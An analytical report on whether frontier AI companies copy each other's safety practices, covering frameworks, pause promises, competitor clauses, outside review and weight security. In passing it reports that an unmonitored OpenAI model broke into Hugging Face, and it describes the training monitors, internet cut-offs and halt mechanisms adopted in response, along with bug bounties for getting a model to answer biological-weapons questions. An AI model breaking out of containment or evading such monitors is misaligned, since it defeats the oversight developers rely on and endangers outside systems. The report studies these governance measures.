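OpenAI is trying to lead on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. On September 14, 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI now prepares explicit safety cases before training runs that it expects to "significantly increase capability" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said that responsible scaling policies and preparedness frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models. He hoped other frontier developers would take up the practice, according to *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site.

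Altman was right about the emphasis of the older frameworks, but he slightly understated what they covered. Anthropic's 2023 policy already called for tests during training and a halt if safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provided for safety case reviews before some releases and large internal deployments. The new practice is writing the safety argument before a large training run starts.

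Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with guidelines on technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft, because each new level of ability can bring surprises. Its current documents are therefore a step toward safety cases and may fall well short of them.

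It will be hard to tell whether a rival follows OpenAI, because a safety case, unlike a public system card, can stay inside the company. A competitor could adopt the practice quietly or claim it without doing much. Outside evaluators may help, since Transluce's terms allow it to read some of OpenAI's safety case documents. It would be good evidence of matching if a rival published its own guidelines, applied them to a named training run and acknowledged OpenAI's, before any law or industry body asked for this.

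That last condition may soon be impossible to meet. OpenAI has since called for shared rules requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. If the industry adopts such rules, safety cases could become common without any company having followed OpenAI's example.

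### The verdicts

| Practice | Leader first? | Follower knew? | Free of a shared cause? | Lasted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, from OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No, both drew on earlier model cards | Yes | Unclear |
| System cards, from OpenAI and Anthropic to xAI | Yes | Yes | Mostly | At least through autumn 2025 | Matched |
| Classifiers for biological weapons | In research, but not in a released product | Probably | No, the companies had similar models and evidence | Yes | Parallel |
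| Cross-company tests | No, the companies acted together | Yes | No, they had an agreement | Unknown | Parallel |
| Stronger tests for automated AI research, after Brown's criticism | Brown criticised a test but offered no practice to copy | Probably | No, outside reviews had already begun | Yes | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators, from Anthropic to OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Largely for the promise, less so for the programme | Too early to tell | Promise matched, practice unclear |
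| Safety cases before training, from OpenAI to rivals | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Unclear |

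## Which practices spread and which do not

Companies rarely match a rival on everything, so the table below counts adopters one practice at a time. It covers the twelve developers with a published safety framework and the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, five of which also have a framework. METR's counts date from December 2025, and the Index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table also includes later changes that companies or their evaluators announced.

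| Practice | First adopter | Others that took it up | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework document | Anthropic, 2023 | 11 | Six of the twelve had all nine of METR's elements |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI, 2023 | 4 of the 8 others in the Index | Closely on weapons and cyberattacks, loosely on AI research and manipulation |
| Published safety reports | OpenAI, 2022 | 4 of the 8 others in the Index | Similar contents, but sometimes late or missing |
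| Misuse classifiers | Anthropic in research, OpenAI in a product, 2025 | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in some form | Different designs |
| Bug bounties for AI systems | No clear first; Google and Meta had them in 2023 | 5 of the 9 in the Index have one | Only Anthropic and OpenAI focus on biological misuse |
| Protection of model weights | Anthropic, 2023 | 10 of the 11 others with frameworks | Widely differing strength; no developer is known to be able to stop state-backed hackers |
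| Numerical risk limits | Magic, 2024 | xAI, and Meta for cyberattacks | Loosely |
| Promise to pause development | Anthropic, 2023 | 7 of the 11 others with frameworks | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened theirs, as Anthropic has |
| Published outside review | Anthropic, 2025 | None yet; OpenAI has pilots under way | Narrower terms at OpenAI |
| Published whistleblower policy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta shared details in a survey |
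| Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic, 2026 | None known | California requires similar information, but companies send it to the state |
| Safety Roadmap | Anthropic, 2026 | None known | No close equivalent |

### How three organisations score the companies

METR compared twelve frameworks against a checklist of nine elements. Eleven covered protecting model weights, but only seven explained how the developer would draw out a model's full ability during tests. Tests that skip this step can make a dangerous model look harmless.

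A company can get a tick on METR's list for a commitment that is weak or does not concern catastrophes. Cohere gets a tick for safeguards on released models, but the risks in its framework are malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the quality of the same twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. For risk analysis, SaferAI looks for paired measurements, so that if a model scores above a set level on a dangerous skill, the company must show that a particular safeguard passes a particular test.

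The AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing, and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best. They decide how much each indicator matters, and the Institute averages the grades. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a company is careless about safety or just discloses little about what it does.

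| Developer | METR's elements, December 2025 | Index grade for its framework, summer 2026 | Overall Index grade, winter 2025 | Overall Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 of 9 | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 of 9 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 9 of 9 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 9 of 9 | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | 6 of 9 | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | D− | D− |
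| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | Not graded | F |

METR and SaferAI reached very different conclusions about the same frameworks in the same month. Half of them had every element on METR's list, yet the median score on SaferAI's scale was about 18 percent. Both results can be correct, because most companies mention the right subjects but few say anything precise about them.

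METR and the Index also differ on xAI. METR credits xAI with an accountability element because its framework describes some intention to provide oversight. The Index's reviewers looked for a named decision-maker and an audit or oversight body, found none, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The Institute recorded no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies, although METR had published a review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report the month before. The discrepancy arises because the Institute examined evaluations of each company's flagship model, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7.

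The Index is not fully independent of SaferAI. The Institute uses SaferAI's criteria to judge frameworks and received SaferAI's underlying evidence, though its own reviewers assign the grades.

### Have the companies become more alike?

The number of frameworks has grown, but companies' grades have not improved to match. Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that some companies were making incremental progress in summer 2025. That winter, the reviewers saw a persistent gap between what frameworks described and what companies did. By summer 2026, four of the eight companies graded in both editions had lower overall grades, three had the same grade and only Meta had a higher one.

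The lowest grade has also fallen, from D− in winter 2025 to F, while the highest is still C+. A race to the top should narrow that gap as weaker companies copy stronger ones. Meta moved closer to the leaders, with a more detailed framework and more outside testing. But xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the Index began, did not answer the Institute's survey.

The Index added indicators on serious incidents and military use and had one new reviewer, which could explain part of the decline. These changes cannot explain the weakened promises to pause, which the reviewers marked down separately. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios concluded from the same edition that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement in place.

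### Cost, visibility and commercial benefit

Most of the practices that spread are cheap for companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic. A framework or safety report takes some staff time. OpenAI's two-month bug bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first method that got the model to answer all five biological test questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a comparable discovery.

Visibility should also affect which practices spread, because outsiders can only reward what they can see. They can read frameworks and safety reports, but companies disclose so little about how they protect model weights that the Institute left weight protection out of the Index. Serious security is also expensive. Even so, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover weight protection.

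Commercial benefit is the most likely reason that securing model weights has spread. The weights are a developer's most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to develop it. A company would want to protect them even without a safety framework, but that interest weakens as security becomes more expensive. Google DeepMind's framework links each dangerous ability to one of the security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. It recommends Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves, only for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic now also recommends Level 4 to the industry but does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

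The adoption of classifiers is harder to explain commercially, since they add computing costs and annoy customers whose harmless requests they block. The leading American developers adopted them or similar protections anyway. The earlier comparison of dates suggests that shared evidence about the models' biological skills probably mattered more than competition. A determined company could also build classifiers within months, unlike the most demanding security measures.

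### Goals that companies can reach

Karnofsky's advice to set ambitious but achievable goals comes from his work at Anthropic, where blocking requests for weapons advice turned out to be such a goal.

The ASL-3 security goal was less clear. Some staff thought Anthropic had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a standard Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the goal did not cover such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met this easier version even without the special limits on outgoing data that it worked hard to install. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from routine security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

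The next level would have required protection against state-backed hackers, and staff saw few options between long-shot projects and small improvements that they hoped would be enough. Karnofsky compares this with running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

The table mostly supports Karnofsky. Classifiers spread, while protection against states was only recommended. His distinction also explains why Anthropic replaced distant requirements with a Roadmap of nearer goals. But he led that change, so he has a reason to describe the old goals as unreachable. A company can also make a goal achievable by lowering it, and outsiders may struggle to tell a realistic goal from an easy one.

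### Practices that cause delay

The promise to pause is the only practice in the table that consists entirely of delay, and the only one in clear retreat. Companies have kept tests and outside evaluations, but they often arrange them so that they do not delay work. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of broad internal use. Testing at that stage can still influence the public release, but it comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. Meta, which scores lower overall, reported that outside testing of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use.

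Trials with human participants show the same pressure. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one on whether PhD-level experts could work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for another, in which novices did laboratory work with help from models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Institute found no such trial for any flagship model in its 2026 Index. Trials are slow and their results are often ambiguous, while companies replace their models every few months. The companies may have run trials on other models, so the missing trials are weaker evidence of this pressure than the retreat from pausing.

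### What the law has changed

Most of the table fits Karnofsky's observation that lawmakers prefer to require what developers already do. Frameworks and safety reports were common among leading developers before California required them, and no American state requires a developer to pause when its safeguards fall behind. The law can't explain why frameworks and reports first spread, though it may stop companies from abandoning them.

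From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Among the companies in the Index, only Anthropic had promised anything similar, an annual outside check on its main procedures. The law will therefore apply a stricter version of Anthropic's promise to companies that had not made it.

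California's law has also lowered the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's current framework both define it as harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses those lower figures in its compliance document but reserves the term for more extreme harm in its voluntary policy.

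Risk Reports may be spreading in a form that the public cannot see. GovAI notes that their contents resemble the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that developers must send to California. A rival could therefore already be doing much of the analysis without publishing it.

### Practices that should have spread but did not

A whistleblower policy is easy to publish, visible to outsiders and causes no delays, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, but a company can have one without publishing its rules. Numerical risk limits are also easy to write, but hardly any company uses them to decide when to act. Outside review can be free, as METR's was at Anthropic.

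Published policies, numerical limits and outside reviews all give others a way to hold the company to account. An employee can quote a published policy against a manager who breaks it. Anyone can check whether a model's score has passed a numerical limit, while a phrase like "significantly help" leaves room for argument. An outside reviewer can publicly contradict the company's conclusions.

The way the frameworks have used numbers supports this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI readily described the size of a catastrophe in figures, which does not commit them to any action. Numerical thresholds that would require a company to make a decision are much rarer. xAI has some, including limits on benchmark scores, but it does not tie them to particular safeguards and says the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

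Companies also keep control over the forms of outside scrutiny that have spread. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bug bounties both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, while Google gives researchers more freedom over when they publish. Four developers in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had outsiders test their flagship models before release. But OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards report about those tests, and Google DeepMind publishes its own summary. Rivals have copied outside testing much more readily than publication by outsiders, which customers, employees and lawmakers would need to compare the companies.

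Risk Reports and the Roadmap are less than a year old, and most developers took longer than that to follow Anthropic's first framework. Embedded evaluators will be a better test of whether companies avoid practices that reduce their control, because OpenAI has already promised to match Anthropic on this. If OpenAI eventually lets its evaluators talk freely to staff and publish what they learn, the claim that companies avoid such practices will look much weaker.

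## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A promise to pause puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when no other developer makes it. Some developers have therefore added competitor clauses to their frameworks, which make a commitment depend on what rivals do. Such a clause can excuse a developer from a safeguard when its rivals are careless, or commit it to one when they are careful. Anthropic has written both kinds, and its move from one to the other in February 2026 started a long argument about the purpose of a safety framework.

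### Exceptions for careless rivals

In September 2023, METR suggested that a framework could allow a developer to keep building more capable models if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk. The developer would first have to try every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

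Anthropic's first policy, published a week earlier, had a much narrower exception. The table compares it with three later clauses.

| Clause | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help with the defence | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
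| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |

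In 2023 Anthropic also chose to measure the danger of a model against what people could do without advanced AI. This meant it could not call its own model safe just because a rival's model already gave the same dangerous help. Anthropic said it made this choice to avoid a race to the bottom.

The 2024 clause reversed much of this. Anthropic reasoned that if a careless rival had already created the danger, Anthropic's own model would add little to that danger, so the company might lower its required safeguards. An ordinary competitor could now trigger an exception that previously only something like a rogue state could have triggered.

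OpenAI's clause modifies a fairly strict rule. The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability, and during development as well for a model that reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind's remark is broader and looser. The company recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers applied them, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

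Anthropic widened its exception before Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote theirs. The two companies may therefore have followed Anthropic's lead on exceptions as well as safeguards, although METR had suggested such clauses to the whole industry in 2023.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Until 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did, with one exception. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy still committed it to pause training if a new model matched the capabilities of one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. As a last resort, Anthropic would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

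In February 2026, Anthropic argued that this approach ignored a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It said that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If Anthropic paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

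The argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Any developer that believes the same about itself could use the argument to justify continuing development.

Anthropic then separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every developer |
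|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
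| Sabotaging the work of an organisation that relies on the model | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them, in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

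Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research, where the recommended safeguards cost the most.

The recommendations also show how cooperation could make safeguards less demanding. Anthropic wants security strong enough to stop the most capable potential thieves outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. A company acting alone has to defend its weights against everyone, including other developers that would not be a concern if they had all joined such a regime.

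Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, it can still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own contribution to that risk is small. It must then publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how that knowledge affected the decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

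Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but made them depend on what its rivals do. An appendix lists three scenarios and defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
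| Rivals have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard significantly reduces risk and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

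If Anthropic were slightly ahead of four competitors, three of them careful and one careless, these promises would not require it to delay, because its lead would not be significant and one rival would lack strong safeguards. The promises also do not cover a model that can help design new weapons but cannot automate AI research.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Its July 2026 policy adds that the company "would strongly consider" a pause even outside the three scenarios, but leaves the decision with Anthropic.

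### How clauses about rivals raise or lower standards

Suppose a careful company's safeguards score 8 on some scale and a careless rival's score 5. Under a clause like Anthropic's from 2024, the careful company could drop to 5 or below, because the clause set no floor. Under OpenAI's clause, it could drop but would have to stay above 5. If the rival had promised to match any better safeguard of similar cost, the rival would move up toward 8.

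A promise to match better safeguards therefore does the most good in the framework of a company that lags behind. Anthropic has made that promise, but it usually leads, so it will rarely have better safeguards to match. GovAI encouraged other companies to make similar commitments.

The default also matters. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could give much the same result with perfect information, but they differ when nobody is sure what rivals are doing.

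| | Rivals are clearly careful | Nobody can tell | Rivals are clearly careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards by default | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | The company may relax |
| Strong safeguards only on evidence | Strong safeguards | No commitment | No commitment |

The middle column probably describes the usual situation, since Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

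### Two companies that would both act

Even companies that sincerely want a safeguard can fail to adopt it if each waits for evidence about the other. Suppose A and B are considering a costly safeguard, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| A does not | 3, −2 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other joins in. Here, a company that adopts alone loses heavily. If A thinks B has adopted with probability *p*, adopting is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to A, and holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.8, and B's payoffs are the same, so each company adopts only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other has.

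Now suppose outsiders can never be more than 60 percent sure that a company has adopted. At 60 percent, the expected payoff is 1.6 for adopting and 2.6 for holding back, so neither company adopts. Each ends up with 2, although both would adopt and get 4 if they could verify what the other had done.

Bluffing alone could explain the 60 percent. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B has the safeguard. Companies with the safeguard always publish a convincing report, but two thirds of companies without it can produce one too. After reading B's report, A's confidence rises only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × ⅔), or 60 percent. A could not solve this by adopting the safeguard first, because B would still be only 60 percent sure that A had it and would hold back.

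If outside reviewers exposed three quarters of the bluffs instead of one third, a convincing report would raise confidence to 80 percent, and both companies could adopt. If the safeguard were less burdensome, so that a company adopting alone got 1 instead of −2, the threshold would fall to 50 percent, and 60 percent confidence would be enough.

The problem gets worse with more competitors. Anthropic's second scenario requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic had three and were independently 60 percent sure of each, it would be only 22 percent sure of all three. To be 80 percent sure of all three, it would need to be about 93 percent sure of each. Conditional promises therefore depend on outside evaluators who can see what a company does and publish what they find.

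### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of the revision object most to its effect on people who had relied on the old policy. Some had decided where to work, or whether to support Anthropic, partly because they believed it would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

He also pointed to Evan Hubinger's reply to a critic who had complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger had said the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the text was clear, and that Anthropic could always change it.

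Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he wishes the original policy had not given that impression so strongly. But he notes that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic put its commitment to pause in bold type and said it would manage its finances to make a pause possible. The policy also explained how the board could approve changes. A careful reader could have known that the promise was revisable, but would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop it altogether.

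Critics also argue that Anthropic, as the leader, has lowered the norm. Under the 2024 clause, it could relax its safeguards only if another developer was crossing a threshold without equivalent protection. Now it may be the first to do so, unless it has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals are careful. This is a bigger change than adding exceptions would have been, because the first company to build a dangerous model cannot say that the danger already existed.

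Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks people should hold a company to account when it breaks a promise, even for good reasons, because otherwise they have little reason to trust its next one.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He mainly argues that no frontier company would have kept such a promise, and that at Anthropic it put pressure on staff to conclude that models were safe. Some commenters noted that he has a large financial interest in the company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, its president. His account of the pressure is still useful evidence, since it does not flatter Anthropic. But besides removing the penalty for finding a model unsafe, Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting outsiders judge whether models were safe, and it has since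 moved some way toward that.

Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic did not wait until it needed the exception. Many people, he says, imagined that using it would alarm the public in a productive way. He thinks that in the current climate nobody would have reacted, and other developers would have learned that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly while there was no emergency.

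Karnofsky expected that some regulators might dismiss the companies' recommendations as empty talk, while others might conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies. He considers both reactions mostly correct. Hubinger had hoped that frameworks would turn into regulation. He now thinks people should have less confidence in the frameworks because sufficiently strong regulation looks very unlikely.

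GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, started out rather negative and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt the company to understate how much risk its models added;
- drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency in return.

They preferred the last of these but still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends the release will not get the same reaction.

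They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. And if the underlying problem is collective action, they wrote, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The collective-action argument doesn't easily answer these criticisms, because none of the measures would let a careless rival overtake Anthropic.

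### OpenAI's slowdown and rewrite

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would pause or slow development significantly because of a voluntary safety framework. OpenAI partly tested that prediction in August. On the 7th, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

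*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power they need. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

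OpenAI therefore accepted a delay and an expensive safeguard without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is the best evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, though it isn't very strong. The company had its own reasons to act after an embarrassing breach, and a two-week delay is very short compared with the years he feared Anthropic might need. Still, the framework's ordinary rule applied, and OpenAI followed it instead of looking for an exception.

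The monitoring could also test Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard. If OpenAI's system is significantly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could run it at a similar cost, Anthropic has committed to a serious effort to catch up.

OpenAI announced on the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as the developments that had made stronger safeguards urgent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra as the company's first Critical model.

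The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) covers the safeguards OpenAI described in November for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. If the rewritten framework keeps the clause about rivals, OpenAI could still relax its requirements when a competitor is careless.

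OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. GovAI had feared that rivals would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to do so, but Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional a year before that revision and OpenAI did so ten months before it, so neither clause can be a reaction to it, and Anthropic was catching up with its rivals in this respect as much as leading them.

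OpenAI also explained its rewrite in terms of its own models, and the monitoring it added made its practice stricter. So far, then, there is little direct support for the fear that Anthropic's retreat would lead other companies to retreat too. No rival is known to have copied the Risk Reports or Roadmap that Anthropic offered in place of the pause promise.

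## Developers that adopt late or never

Competitor clauses matter most when some rivals have no framework. In late 2026 those rivals included Z.ai, which makes the open-weight model that is best at cyberattacks. Anyone can download and run such a model. The table, based mainly on METR's list and Zhu's September 2026 count, sorts developers by what they have promised and published.

| Group | Developers |
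|---|---|
| Published a framework and kept revising it | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Published, but late, thinly or mostly without revision | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Signed the Seoul commitments but published no full framework | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |
| Never signed and never published | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

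The companies in the first row have kept their documents current, though the updates often loosened them. Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions in April 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Most companies in the second row have never revised theirs.

A framework from Inflection AI would change little now, because Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. The missing frameworks from Mistral and Z.ai matter more because both companies still compete near the frontier.

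### xAI's late framework

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a document on February 10, 2025, as the Paris summit opened. But xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) applied only to future models "not currently in development". It therefore put no limits on Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. The company promised an updated version within three months. May 10 passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of a watchdog group, The Midas Project.

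xAI published the final version, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), on August 20, more than three months late and six weeks after it released Grok 4. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control. It defines a catastrophe fairly broadly, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks refer to thousands of deaths.

The safeguards attached to that definition drew harsh criticism. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the biggest change from the draft was the removal of its thresholds for test results. The Future of Life Institute, however, found numerical limits in the final version. Both can be right because, as the institute noted, these limits apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. The company can use such a limit to detect a failing filter, but not to determine when a model has become dangerous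 enough to need a stronger one.

A week after the final version came out, Elon Musk said an engineer had taken xAI's entire code base. AI Lab Watch thought the security xAI claimed to have should have made this impossible, since outside thieves can also work through an insider. The blog gave xAI some credit for planning third-party reviews and assessments of its internal use of AI.

xAI then published a further document, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), on December 31, the day before California's law took effect. The institute's June 2026 evidence still listed the August version, so its low grade for xAI may not reflect the newer one. The first and last of these documents arrived at a government deadline, and the only date that xAI set for itself was the one it missed. Rivals' criticism may have helped to produce a model card for Grok 4, but there is little sign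 that competition produced the framework.

### Chinese developers, one by one

No Chinese company has published a safety framework of its own, but their records differ.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed in Seoul with the first group and so has broken the clearest promise. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, it answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, but the institute criticised it for leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". Yet according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

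MiniMax and 01.AI have also broken their Seoul promise, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never made one. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. The institute found that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about how its models misbehave.

Moonshot has no framework, but it came close to making a safety commitment in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed a ban on exporting AI that generates malware, so Moonshot may have been responding to that proposal as much as to any rival. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up a new safety department, according to that month's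 *AI Safety in China* from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

### China's own commitments and framework

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including several of these, signed a set of AI safety commitments drawn up with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In the clauses closest to a safety framework, signatories agree to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", explain how they identify and reduce risks, and take suitable precautions with open models. Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

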